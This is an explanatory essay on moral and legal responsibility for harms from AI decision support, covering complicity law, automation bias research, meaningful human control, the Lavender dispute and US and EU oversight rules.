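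States have their own rule in Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. A state is responsible for assisting another state's unlawful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful if the assisting state committed it. The Commission's commentary adds that the assisting state must intend to facilitate the act, a requirement not in the article itself. A government that shares phone records with an ally, knowing that the ally uses them to find and kill civilians, could be responsible under either reading. A government that shares them for counterterrorism and later hears of a mistaken strike probably would not be, though that defence would be much harder to use the next time. The article does not cover a private company's sale unless the law attributes the sale to the state.

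### From Twitter to Cisco

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh et al* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered companies whose services anyone can use. After an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes people liable for aiding and abetting terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew Islamic State recruited on their platforms, and that their algorithms recommended its content to people likely to be interested.

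The Court used six factors from an older case to decide whether help is substantial: the nature of the act, the amount of help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship to the wrongdoer, the helper's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. In the older case, a woman had helped her partner, a burglar, turn stolen goods into wealth that looked legitimate. She was liable for a killing he committed during a burglary, although she was not there. She had helped so regularly that he could rely on her help every time he went out to steal.

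A court must weigh the factors together, so a helper who contributed less must have known more to be liable. The factors are meant to identify "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong. The Court unanimously held that the family had not alleged such participation. The platforms treated Islamic State like billions of other users, their algorithms matched any content to any interested user, and nothing linked the platforms to this attack. The Court worried that a broader rule would make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of what they sell.

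Unlike Twitter, a company that supplies decision support to police negotiates a contract with a known customer, may adapt the classifier to that customer's needs, and often maintains it for years. The software's only function is to pick out people for officers to detain. These facts strengthen the case for liability on the factors of relationship, amount and duration. But a manager who thinks the list contains only criminals still lacks the required state of mind, however long the contract. A manager who has seen the names and keeps sending updates is much more likely to be liable. The statute in Taamneh covers only terrorism, so protesters would need to sue under another law, even if a court applied the same reasoning.

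The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) concerned allegations much closer to that manager's case. Members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement claimed that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that let China identify and apprehend them. Some described torture in which their captors used personal information from the system's databases, according to Oyez, a website on the Court's cases. The members also accused Cisco of tailoring its marketing to the persecution. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* reports that Cisco denies wrongdoing and says it does not customise products to facilitate repression.

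The case began in 2011, and the allegations never went to trial. On 23 June 2026 the Court held that neither of the two statutes the plaintiffs relied on allows private lawsuits for aiding and abetting. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) gives the votes as 6–3 on the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue over some violations of international law, and 8–1 on the Torture Victim Protection Act. Justice Barrett wrote that courts cannot create new rights to sue over violations of international law.

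When the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), it left out a question in Cisco's petition about whether a helper must share the wrongdoer's purpose or only know of it. The judgment therefore leaves the main disagreement about facilitation open. It removes a way of suing, but a company that wins on this ground has not shown that its conduct was innocent.

Critics think the practical result is much the same. A student law review article, *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, draws on Justice Sotomayor's dissent to argue that the majority used the separation of powers to overturn precedent and close off nearly any meaningful claim for complicity in torture. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, whose author had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, objects that the Court could have sent the case back to the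 lower courts to examine the evidence. That article's title overstates the ruling, which leaves criminal law and export controls in place. But those depend on a government deciding to act, and the victims have lost a way to bring a case themselves.

Arguments about military suppliers have relied on complicity too. In a 2025 report, *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide*, the UN special rapporteur Francesca Albanese argued that companies providing Israel with cloud computing, surveillance and AI tools were complicit in international crimes. She urged the International Criminal Court and national courts to investigate executives. Israel rejected the report as groundless. To convict an executive, a prosecutor would have to show what that person knew about particular crimes and how the company's services contributed to them.

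Getting that evidence can be difficult even for the supplier. In August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. The next month, Microsoft said its review had found support for parts of the report, and that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The review used Microsoft's own business records and did not look at the customer's data.

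## The knowledge condition and automation bias

The officer at the barrier has better evidence than a distant supplier, because the man she is about to detain is standing in front of her. She can compare his face with the wanted man's photograph and ask him his name. If she skips these checks and detains an innocent traveller because the classifier flagged him, she does not know he is innocent. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether we could reasonably have expected her to know.

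Automation bias might excuse a person who does harm on a machine's advice. Psychologists have found since the 1990s that people trust machines too much even when they can easily check them, and nobody chooses this tendency.

### Reasonable and biased reliance

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong output, and an error of omission when they miss something because the machine did not report it. An officer who detains an innocent man because a classifier wrongly flagged him may be making an error of commission. If the classifier misses a wanted man and she doesn't look at his face because her screen is blank, she makes an error of omission. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, as discarding an algorithm in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence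 for relying on the algorithm.

An officer can detain an innocent person without being biased. Suppose she compares each of the 135 flagged travellers with the photograph that led to the flag. She finds a plain mismatch, such as a missing scar, for 36 of the 45 innocent people. She also finds one for 9 of the 90 wanted people, because their photographs are out of date.

| Flagged travellers | Wanted | Innocent | Share innocent |
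|---|---|---|---|
| Face fits the photograph | 81 | 9 | 10% |
| Plain mismatch | 9 | 36 | 80% |
| All | 90 | 45 | 33% |

If she detains everyone whose face fits the photograph, one in ten of them will be innocent. If the law allows detention on those odds, she relies on the flag reasonably each time, even when it is wrong. If she detains a man who plainly doesn't match, she relies on the flag far more than the evidence warrants, and she is just as biased if he turns out to be one of the nine wanted people with old photographs. If she releases a man whose face fits because she distrusts computers, that is algorithm aversion, even if he is innocent.

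An officer who never looks at the photograph cannot tell the two groups apart. If looking would have taken her only a few seconds, she also shows automation bias, which includes failing to gather evidence as well as ignoring it.

### Experiments in a simulated cockpit

Many of the early experiments concerned aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes one in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

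The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it when it contradicted instruments that they knew to be perfect. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

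In the experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. The aid made them less vigilant but still improved their results, because it was usually right. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presents the experiment as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits, but an airline could reasonably install such an aid while knowing that its pilots would sometimes trust it too much.

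Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 other students, some working alone and some in pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they must. She told a third group that they must check and also explained automation bias and how to avoid it. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction.

The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference. Neither the word on the screen nor a second crew member helped, and nothing reduced errors of omission.

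Making people answer for their performance did not clearly help either. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on some pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

### Nine thousand adults and 236 cadets

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more aircraft, which were partly obscured.

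After most of these judgements, participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

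But the curve combines good changes, in which someone gives up a wrong answer on good advice, with bad ones. An appendix to the paper separates them. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This is better evidence that knowing more about AI helps people use it, although people with more AI background may also differ in other ways.

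Soldiers might behave differently from the public, which matters now that the US military relies on systems such as Maven to find targets. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

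The paper contains two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers. Its summary tables give 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets, but its discussion of the results gives 11.6% and 6.5%. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference, though cadets changed their answers less often in both sets.

Errors matter more for blame than changes do. To count errors, Kahn and colleagues used only the AI advice given in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

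| | Young public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not change when the AI was right | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all the rounds analysed, whether the AI was right or wrong. The last row gives a better idea of the risk. It comes from a statistical model of only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Young members of the public followed wrong advice they could check nearly one time in five, and cadets did so about one time in twelve.

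Kahn and colleagues treat the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias. The number of rounds casts doubt on this. They say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But 702 people had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 45% of them, which gives about 1,580 rounds with advice, almost exactly the number analysed. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 519. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and kept her answer after the AI confirmed it would count as averse to algorithms.

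The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but it does not show that military training reduces the bias. West Point selects its students, and the cadets who took part were volunteers. They answered in 2025, while the public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. The task was also easier than judging whether a stranger is the man in an old photograph, since participants only compared the wings and tail of an aircraft with a guide, and nobody suffered if they were wrong. Because participants gave a first answer before they saw advice, the experiment could not measure errors of omission.

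Experienced people are also prone to automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong recommendations from a decision support system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow them.

### Rejecting a machine that is right

Kahn and colleagues give a military example of algorithm aversion, the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They state that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favour of their own wrong judgement.

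This was algorithm aversion if Aegis displayed an identification and the crew overruled it. But if it displayed only readings, such as the aircraft's altitude, and the crew had to work out what the aircraft was, they could have misread a correct altitude without distrusting the machine. The difference matters for blame, because a person who overrules an identification knows there is evidence against her judgment, while a person who misreads a display may think all the evidence supports it.

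Algorithm aversion may attract less blame than automation bias in ordinary police work. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are equally bad. An officer who ignores a correct flag usually does nothing, so the wanted man walks away. But in their account of the Vincennes, rejecting the machine's output led the crew to fire.

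### Does automation bias excuse the officer?

The argument for excusing an officer who trusts a wrong flag goes like this:

1. A person who does harm in ignorance deserves blame only if she could reasonably have avoided her ignorance.
2. Automation bias is a predictable tendency that operators do not choose.
3. A person cannot reasonably avoid ignorance that comes from a tendency she did not choose.
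4. Therefore an operator who does harm because of automation bias does not deserve blame.

The third premise is false as it stands. An unchosen tendency excuses people only to the extent that they could not have known about it or could not have done much to counter it. A driver does not choose to become sleepy on a long night journey, but he can stop and rest. If he feels his eyes closing, keeps driving and crashes, his sleepiness does not excuse him.

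The experiments give the officer some support on both points. All but one of Skitka's students followed at least one wrong instruction, although they knew the aid was fallible and had perfect instruments to check it against. When nearly everyone makes a mistake under good conditions, calling it unreasonable in one person seems harsh. But some students made one error while others made six, and explaining the bias reduced errors by about a third. So people can resist the tendency, at least if they know about it.

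Whether the officer knows about automation bias may depend on what she did earlier. Ignorance is culpable when it results from an earlier failure that was the person's fault. Suppose the police force held a training session on automation bias, and she skipped it to watch football. At the barrier she doesn't realise that she is trusting the classifier too much, but that ignorance is her fault. An officer whose force never held such a session has a better excuse.

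Tracing blame back to an earlier failure is difficult because that failure has to meet the knowledge condition too. If the officer thought the session only covered how to log in, she did not know what she was missing, and we would have to look for an even earlier failure. Some philosophers conclude that people are rarely to blame for what they do in ignorance, since the search seldom reaches an act the person knew was wrong. Others ask only whether the person had the evidence and the ability to notice her mistake, which seems closer to how people judge one another. The driver in Duff's example who had not checked his steering for years has no excuse, even if he never decided to neglect it. By the same standard, an officer who has time to look and misses an obvious mismatch can deserve blame.

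A duty to corroborate weakens the excuse further. Suppose police rules require her to find a second piece of evidence, such as an identity document, before she detains anyone. If she skips this step, she knows what she is doing under one description but not under another. She does not know that she is detaining an innocent man, but she does know that she is detaining a man without checking who he is. She knows this even if automation bias leads her to trust the machine's advice. If she had time to check, she deserves blame for not checking, whether or not he is innocent.

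This works less well against an officer who checks and sees what the flag led her to expect. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots, when describing their decisions afterwards, were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An officer could swear in the same way that she saw the scar. If she really looked, automation bias excuses her more than it excuses a colleague who never did, because as far as she could tell she had done her duty. But that colleague might also honestly remember seeing the scar, so an inquiry can't tell the two apart by memory alone.

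It can even be unclear when the officer made her decision. Crompton (2021), in *The decision-point-dilemma*, argues that decision support raises a further problem of responsibility because it can influence its users' decisions, sometimes greatly. An essay on the website Machine Learning for Science (2021) discusses who decides, and when, if you have resolved in advance to follow a weather forecast about whether to take an umbrella. An officer who resolves before her shift to detain everyone the classifier flags has made the important decision before she meets any traveller. She had time then to ask how often flags are wrong, so being busy at the barrier is a weak excuse. Another officer may begin by checking every face and slowly stop after a few hundred correct flags. She never resolved to defer to the classifier, and there may be no moment at which she should have noticed that she had started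 to.

### Blame for whoever designed the task

The second premise of the argument helps the officer but counts against her superiors. If automation bias is predictable, the people who put the classifier at the barrier could have predicted it, and they had more time to think about it than she did.

One view is that the blame moves entirely to the people who produced the advice. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, gives the example of a nurse who correctly applies guidelines that overlook cases like his patient's. He has done nothing wrong, and departing from them would have violated his professional duties, so responsibility goes back to whoever wrote the guidelines.

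If the officer has orders to detain everyone the classifier flags, she is like the nurse. Kahn and colleagues argue similarly that if an army's standard procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error comes from the senior officers who wrote the procedures, and a soldier who follows them is not showing automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile systems killed three people. Automated tracking and identification failed, but the organisation's practice of defaulting to the automated settings also contributed.

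However, the nurse's excuse holds only if he had no discretion. If the police tell the officer to use her own judgement and she follows the flag without thinking, she has not carried out her instructions correctly. Her superiors may have made her mistake likely, but it is still partly hers. We can blame them for how they designed the task and her for not using her judgement, since these are separate failures.

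Skitka's results limit what superiors can claim to have done about the problem. In her experiment, neither an order to verify nor an on-screen reminder made a significant difference. A police force that adds "check every match" to its manual makes it easier to blame officers who do not check, but it may not get officers to check much more often. According to Romeo and Conti's 2025 review, which Kahn and colleagues draw on, the most effective designs actively encourage users to think critically about an output and verify it independently. At the station, for example, the software might hide the suggested name until the officer has typed in the name on the traveller's identity document. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, but because all of them did, the experiment cannot show whether this helped.

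A more accurate classifier may not solve the problem either. Lyell and Coiera reported in a 2016 review that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Suppose that the officer who checks every photograph catches 36 of the 45 false flags, so that nine innocent people end up in cells. The police then buy a better classifier that produces only 15 false flags. If she comes to trust it so much that she catches only three of them, 12 innocent people end up in cells. Officials at headquarters could have foreseen that she would become less careful.

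*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* draws a stricter conclusion from such complacency. It argues that, outside certain special circumstances, organisations should not use algorithmic tools for high-stakes decisions unless the tools are significantly better than humans at the task. Presumably, if the human will stop checking, the tool has to be good enough to work without her. On this view, a force that installs a mediocre classifier and relies on officers to catch its mistakes is at fault from the start, because their alertness was never a sound safeguard. An officer may still sometimes be to blame for letting her attention lapse.

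### Does a decider need the machine's reasons?

Besides lacking knowledge about the traveller, the officer usually doesn't know why the classifier flagged him. Some philosophers argue that a person often needs to know why a system produced its output to be responsible for following it. This means knowing which considerations affected the output, whether each counted for or against it, and how much.

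Suppose a personnel manager rejects a job applicant on the advice of a ranking program. The program marked her down because she is Black, but an independent body has certified it as reliable, so the manager has good reason to trust it. He knows he is rejecting her but does not know he is discriminating against her, and could not reasonably have found out. He is therefore not responsible for discrimination, although he made the decision that excluded her. If the program had shown him that it relied on her postcode and university, he might have recognised these as signs of race and become suspicious.

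The argument goes further when the manager and the program disagree. Suppose he ranks the applicant among the best three and the program does not. The program may be biased, or its ranking may reflect the fact that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Unless he knows the basis for the ranking, he cannot tell whether following it would wrong her or ignoring it would harm his company. Supporters of the argument conclude that either choice would be arbitrary and that he is not directly responsible for it. They also consider the program's advice pointless when it agrees with him, because he would have made the same decision anyway.

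A track record can do some of the work that this argument assigns to reasons. Suppose the program is right about 90% of applicants and the manager about 70%, each judging simply whether an applicant is suitable, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the program is right is

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.79

Following the program is then a sensible bet rather than an arbitrary choice. Agreement is useful too, because when the manager and the program give the same answer, it is right about 95% of the time. The manager can know these odds without knowing any of the program's reasons, and knowing that he risks wronging someone may be enough to make him responsible if he does. But he can't tell from the odds whether this applicant is one of the exceptions, or whether the exceptions are mostly Black women. To find out, he needs either the program's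 reasons or someone who has tested it for bias.

Kahn and colleagues also raise a practical objection, warning that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Some methods build a simpler model that behaves like the original program for similar cases, and then explain the simpler model. The resulting explanation can be plausible and still leave out what produced the output. An officer who reads that the classifier matched the traveller's eyes and jaw may look only at those features and not notice the missing scar.

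Supporters of the argument accept that too much detail can distract people, so they would give the most relevant reasons first and more on request. That might work for a manager who has an afternoon to compare ten applicants, but an officer with a queue at the barrier is unlikely to ask for more. If the explanation misleads her, she knows less about the traveller than she thinks, yet her superiors can say they gave her everything she needed to decide responsibly.

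## The control condition and meaningful human control

An officer may know exactly how often the classifier's flags are wrong, but if her sergeant has forbidden her to release anyone it flags, she cannot help an innocent traveller. She meets the knowledge condition for blame but not the control condition. In debates about military AI, enough control is usually called "meaningful human control". The outcome must depend on human reasons and be traceable to a human who understood what he or she was doing.

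### From a campaign phrase to a theory

Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 note on military doctrine described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as legal if the system assessed the rules of war properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* pointed out that some human sets the parameters of even the most autonomous weapon, so a promise of "human control" excludes very little. It called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements:

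- **Information:** the operator and the planners know about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon, and why anyone suggested this target.
- **Action:** a human does something positive to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

The campaign was about autonomous weapons, but the information requirement also applies to decision support, because people who approve a machine's recommendation often don't know the reason for it. The action requirement is much easier to meet, because a click is a positive action. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to.

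At a UN meeting on weapons, Article 36 (2013) had asked delegates at what point human control stops being meaningful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to answer with a theory of how people control their ordinary actions. On that theory, by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, the process that leads to an act must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of how she decides, so she cannot blame the coin. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to processes that include machines, and arrive at two necessary conditions:

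- **Tracking:** the whole decision-making system, including its human operators, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
- **Tracing:** at least one human who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and that other people may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects.

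### Tracking at the station

Tracking depends on what would happen if the facts were different. The officer's reason for detaining a traveller is that the traveller is wanted. The barrier tracks that reason when it would stop the traveller if he were wanted and let him through if he were not. No classifier does this every time, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to decide how much reliability is enough.

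A system can also give good results by tracking the wrong thing. In one reported case, a program told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. If most photographs of wanted people were taken under harsh police lighting, the station's classifier might do well in tests and then flag anyone who walks under a bright lamp.

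The officer can make up for some of this, because tracking applies to the software and the people together. With the same software, the barrier tracks the facts much better if she compares faces with photographs and catches 36 of the 45 false flags than if she approves every flag. She can also respond to reasons the software has missed. Suppose a court cancels a man's warrant at noon, but the classifier's list updates only overnight. He will go free that afternoon only if someone at the barrier can look up the warrant.

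A US congressional commission opened a hearing in September 2026 with an example from Iraq, Military Times reports. In Kirkuk in 2004, army squad leader Nick Ellison came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's eyes and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Even if it had identified the gun correctly, a system that treated anyone firing a machine gun as an enemy would have misidentified these men.

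Tracking does not require good reasons. When the chief of police adds peaceful protesters to the list, the barrier follows his reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result. They argue that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, which is part of why she is culpable. Meaningful control therefore does not guarantee that a system's behavior is acceptable.

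### Tracing at the station

Suppose the company's engineer knows that one flag in three is wrong but assumes that the police will check them all and be responsible for any mistakes. The officer knows people will blame her for a wrongful detention, but nobody has trained her, so she believes the flags are nearly always right. Each has half of the understanding that tracing requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same situation with programmers and military commanders, and conclude that nobody satisfies the condition, because one person has to have both halves. It would help to tell the officer the error rates and to make the engineer answer for how customers use the product.

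The officer also has some responsibility to find out for herself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of pilots, who should check before a flight whether the aircraft's collision avoidance system will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Pilots have to rely on engineers and inspectors for much of this, so designers have a duty to make the check possible. Before her shift, the officer could ask how often flags are wrong and how long she will have for each. If the company refuses to tell her, it becomes responsible for her ignorance.

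The tracing condition is weaker than it first appears, because one person can satisfy it for every station in the country. An official at headquarters would be enough, if he understands the error rates and accepts that he will have to answer for them. He can change the threshold, but he cannot release a traveller he has never heard of. That traveller might still spend the night in a cell, although he would know whom to complain to afterwards.

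### What an approver needs

At the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's September 2026 hearing, the Ukrainian AI governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of Congress, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that the human who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. Approval amounts to control only if the approver has time to look, information that does not depend on the machine, authority to refuse, and a real chance of changing the outcome by refusing.

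Time is the easiest to calculate. The number of seconds available for each case is

seconds per case = reviewers × seconds available / cases

Suppose all the travellers in the screening example pass within an hour, and properly checking a face, a document and a warrant takes three minutes.

| Station | Flags in an hour | Seconds per flag with one officer | Officers needed for three-minute checks |
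|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1,000 travellers) | 135 | 27 | 7 |
| Busier (10,000 travellers) | 585 | 6 | 30 |

One officer working alone can check 20 flags properly in that hour, which is 15% of the flags at the original station and about 3% at the busier one. Someone must decide what happens to the other flagged travellers. The police could hire more officers, raise the threshold, or give flagged travellers somewhere to wait so that no one has to rush because of the queue. Without any of these changes, an officer who is told to be careful will still have too little time to check every flag properly.

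A similar calculation in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, uses the widely cited figure of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran to get about 86 seconds per targeting decision. This assumes that one person reviews every decision, one after another. With 20 teams working in parallel, each would have nearly half an hour per strike, and some of the work could have been done weeks before. The strike rate shows how much reviewing an army has to do, but the time spent on each review also depends on how many people were reviewing.

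Time does not help much if all the evidence comes from the same source as the mistake, as when the data broker has put the traveller's photograph in a wanted man's record. The officer then needs evidence from another source, such as the traveller's identity document.

The officer's authority to refuse the machine's advice also has to exist in practice. If she must write a page to justify each release but nothing to justify a detention, she will soon learn which decision her superiors prefer. And if her sergeant routinely locks up the people she releases, her refusals make no difference to them.

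In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software takes away a person's options. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but for some participants an AI system greyed out all but four, two or one of them. Everyone could also reject all the actions. In the last emergency, every available action led to a crash.

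People left with a single action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did. They also felt they had known less and played less of a causal role. They rarely used their option to reject everything, probably because doing so could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this kind of option a pseudo-choice and argue that it should not satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight.

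People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. A designer might use this by adding a second, useless button so that overseers keep feeling responsible. But the study measured only how responsible people felt, not how much control they had. People with one option made better decisions than everyone else, which is unsurprising because the simulated AI never removed the right answer in the first nine emergencies. If the system made mistakes, removing the other options would remove the human's chance to correct it.

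### The dispute over Lavender

The public dispute over Lavender, the Israeli database described earlier, is largely about whether human approval was nominal. Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers to report for +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects for assassination with little human oversight. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* repeats the report's figure of 37,000 people and quotes an officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

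According to a passage from the investigation that Longreads (2024) reproduces, the 20 seconds let the officer make sure that the target was male. If that is right, the check could not track the reason that mattered, because belonging to an armed group can make someone a lawful target but being a man does not. The check might reveal that a woman was using a fighter's phone, but not that his brother was.

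The officer's caseload does not explain why he spent so little time. Even at 50 targets a day, 20-second checks take less than 17 minutes in total. Spending ten minutes on each of the 37,000 people would take about 6,200 hours, or 16 eight-hour days for 50 analysts. Ten minutes may be far too little for such a decision, and the officer may have had other work. But if the checks really were this short, it was probably because commanders wanted speed or thought longer checks were not worth the trouble.

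Tara John reports for CNN that the sources put Lavender's known error rate at 10%. If that means one flag in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people on the list should not have been there. If it is a false alarm rate, the number of people wrongly listed depends on how many people the system scored, as it does at the station.

The Israeli army, the IDF, denied the central claims. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a system or a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm for each strike. A report in the NZ Herald conflicts with part of this account, describing Lavender as a machine-learning tool that uses a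 percentage score to predict how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group.

In a later JNS article, *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, an unnamed Israeli military source contests the 20-second account more directly. Responding to *NAZA*, a documentary about the bombing of Gaza, he describes five stages: intelligence work, operational planning, legal review, authorisation by a commander, and reassessment as new information comes in. He says the film's anonymous interviewees typically saw only the first stage, and that being listed in Lavender does not make anyone a target.

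This could reconcile much of the evidence, because a 20-second check at one stage could precede hours of work at later ones. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also finds the opposing accounts at least partly compatible, and treats the vetting of the machine's initial output as the main legal and ethical issue. But later stages protect a wrongly identified man only if someone checks his identity again. A lawyer assessing whether a strike on a militant would kill too many neighbours may simply accept that he is a militant. The JNS source says that legal advisers review the intelligence as well as the plan, but not how often they reject an identification.

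The two sides agree that a tool called Lavender exists, that intelligence staff use it, and that a human approves each strike. Intelligence officers also described very short checks to reporters. It has not been established how common such checks were, how many strikes followed them, or how often later reviewers caught a mistake. The army's statement mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did, and an army can have strict rules that its staff ignore. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. Records of how long each reviewer had a file open and how often reviewers said no would settle much of the dispute.

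Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. That finding makes a cursory review of the tools' results harder to defend, though it does not show how long anyone spent reviewing them.

### What American and European rules require

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Military Times still described it in those terms in September 2026. The Pentagon chose the word "judgment" rather than "control". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a human to approve every target.

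Whether the directive covers decision support depends on where the software is. The directive applies to weapon systems, and its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that points out or prioritises potential targets for an operator. It therefore seems to cover software inside a drone that highlights vehicles for the pilot. A separate intelligence database that produces a list of names is not a weapon system on any natural reading, even if every name on the list leads to a strike. The laws of war still apply to those strikes, but the directive's requirements for designing and testing weapons do not clearly apply to the database.

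The European Union's AI Act is more specific about what a human overseer needs. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These provisions cover most of what an approver needs, although Article 14 does not set a minimum time per case.

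For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. At the station, a second officer who is as good as the first and makes independent mistakes would catch about seven of the nine false flags the first misses, so about two innocent people would go to a cell. If both officers rely on the same misleading photograph, the second may catch none. But the first officer also wrongly releases nine of the 90 wanted people the classifier flags, and an independent second officer would wrongly release about eight more.

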